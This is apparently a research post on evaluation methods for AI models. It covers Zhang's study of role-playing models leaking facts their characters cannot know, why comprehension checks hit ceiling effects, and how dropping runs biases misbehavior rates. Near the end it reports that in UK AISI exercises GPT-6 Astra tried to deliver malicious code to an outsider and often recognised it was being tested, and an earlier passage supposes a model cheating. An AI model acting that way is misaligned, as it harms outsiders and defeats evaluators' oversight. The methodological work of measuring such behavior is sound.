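Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, used separate questions to rule out a misunderstanding. Models played game characters who, for example, overhear a conversation in Spanish but don't speak it. A companion then asks the character what the speakers said. The model understands the Spanish, so it has to leave out of its reply what its character can't know. Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. Zhang measured leaking as the share of replies that name their own scene's fact minus the share that name the twin's fact, so that lucky guesses cancel out.

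In a separate request with the same description of the character and the scene, Zhang asked each model whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Across 11 models that anyone can download, the leak was 66.7 percentage points in all scenes and 68.4 points in the scenes where the model had answered correctly. Most of these models could state what their character knew but didn't act on it. Asking the question separately again meant that it did not affect the scored replies. However, the 68.4-point figure is based on scenes selected by a post-treatment answer, so the 66.7-point figure is the better starting point.

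### Questions that every run passes

Zhang also tested six commercial models. All six answered the question about the character correctly in at least 96% of scenes, but they differed widely in how much they leaked. Three never leaked by more than 1 point in the main conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked by 26 points when the scene only listed the languages its character spoke, and by 36 points when the scene stated that the character had not understood the speech.

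When nearly every run passes a check, there is a ceiling effect, and the check can't explain why some runs behave differently from others. Dropping the 4% of scenes that Sonnet might have misread would change its leak of 26 points by about 5 points at most. Attention checks written for people seem even less useful, since an AI agent passed nearly all of them in online surveys.

Rule questions can still show that a weak model doesn't understand the rules. For a strong model, a researcher learns more by changing one fact that should change its behavior, as economists do when they replace human partners with computers. Zhang included scenes in which the character could hear and understand the speech. The models that rarely leaked repeated the content in about 99% of their replies to these scenes, so they distinguished what the character could know from what it couldn't. A model that refused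 to repeat any conversation would have failed this test, though it could have answered the question correctly.

Behavior can also change when the facts stay the same. When Zhang changed the layout of the scene information given to Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, its leakage of speech that the character couldn't hear rose from 0 to 62 points. Passing a check in one layout therefore gives little assurance about another, so researchers should ask their check questions about the same text that the model receives in the scored run.

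Longer reasoning can matter more than the information a model has. Sonnet's leak fell from 26 points to 3 at a higher reasoning setting, although it had already answered the question about the character almost perfectly at the lower one.

### What dropping runs does to the result

Suppose a researcher scores 100 runs of a model and questions a copy of each to see whether the model understood the scenario.

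| | Runs | Misbehaved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Failed the check | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 28 | 28% |

The model misbehaves in 28% of all runs in this scenario, including those where it misunderstood, and in 40% of the runs that pass the check. Neither figure is necessarily how often it would misbehave if it always understood. The 40% would be right if the model would have misbehaved just as often in the failing runs had it understood the scenario. But the passing runs may differ in other ways. For instance, the model may have reasoned for longer in those runs and so found more opportunities to cheat.

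Without that assumption, she can work out only a range. If the 60 passing runs stayed as they were, they would contribute 24 cases of misbehavior. The other 40 could contribute anywhere from none to 40, so the rate could lie anywhere from 24% to 64%. The range is always as wide as the failure rate, here 40 points, and it doesn't yet include sampling error. (It covers all 100 runs, unlike trimming bounds, which cover only always-passers.)

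She might have to accept such a range with people, but with a model she can rewrite the confusing part of the scenario and start 100 new runs at little cost. If 95 of them pass, the range shrinks to 5 points. The new wording may change the model's behavior for other reasons, such as making the scenario look more like a test, so she should also compare how often each version arouses suspicion.

Comparing models after excluding the scenarios they misunderstood is riskier, because stronger models tend to understand more. Suppose a weaker and a stronger model are tested on 60 simple and 40 complicated scenarios, and both misbehave in the same 24 simple and 4 complicated ones. The weaker model understands only the simple scenarios, while the stronger one understands them all. After exclusion, the weaker model's misbehavior rate is 40% (24 of 60) and the stronger model's is 28% (28 of 100), even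 though both misbehaved in the same scenarios.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios understood | 60 | 100 |
| Misbehavior in all scenarios | 28% | 28% |
| Misbehavior in scenarios it understood | 40% | 28% |

The two models did the same thing in every scenario, but after exclusion the stronger one appears to misbehave 12 points less often. The researcher can avoid this by comparing them only on the 60 scenarios that both understood, where both misbehave 40% of the time. But that figure does not measure behavior in complicated scenarios, which may be closer to the work people give strong models.

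Exclusion changed which models contributed to Zhang's results. One of the 11, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrongly answered in every scene that the character understood the foreign speech, so none of its replies count toward the 68.4 points. Its leak was 50 points, and leaving it out of the average for all scenes would by itself raise that average from 66.7 to 68.4. The small increase is therefore not evidence that models leak more when they understand the scene.

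Excluding runs for suspicion can remove nearly all the data from a strong model. In UK AISI's 100 simulated exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of its 300 runs, but it stated in 89% of the 300 that its tool results were fabricated. Dropping those runs would leave about 33. Without the suspicion, the roughly 267 dropped runs could have gone either way, so even if the other 33 stayed the same, the possible attack rates would span 89 percentage points. Järviniemi and colleagues kept all 300 runs and reported the suspicion beside the attack rate, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of their main results for the replayed incident because they couldn't be confident what its behavior there meant.
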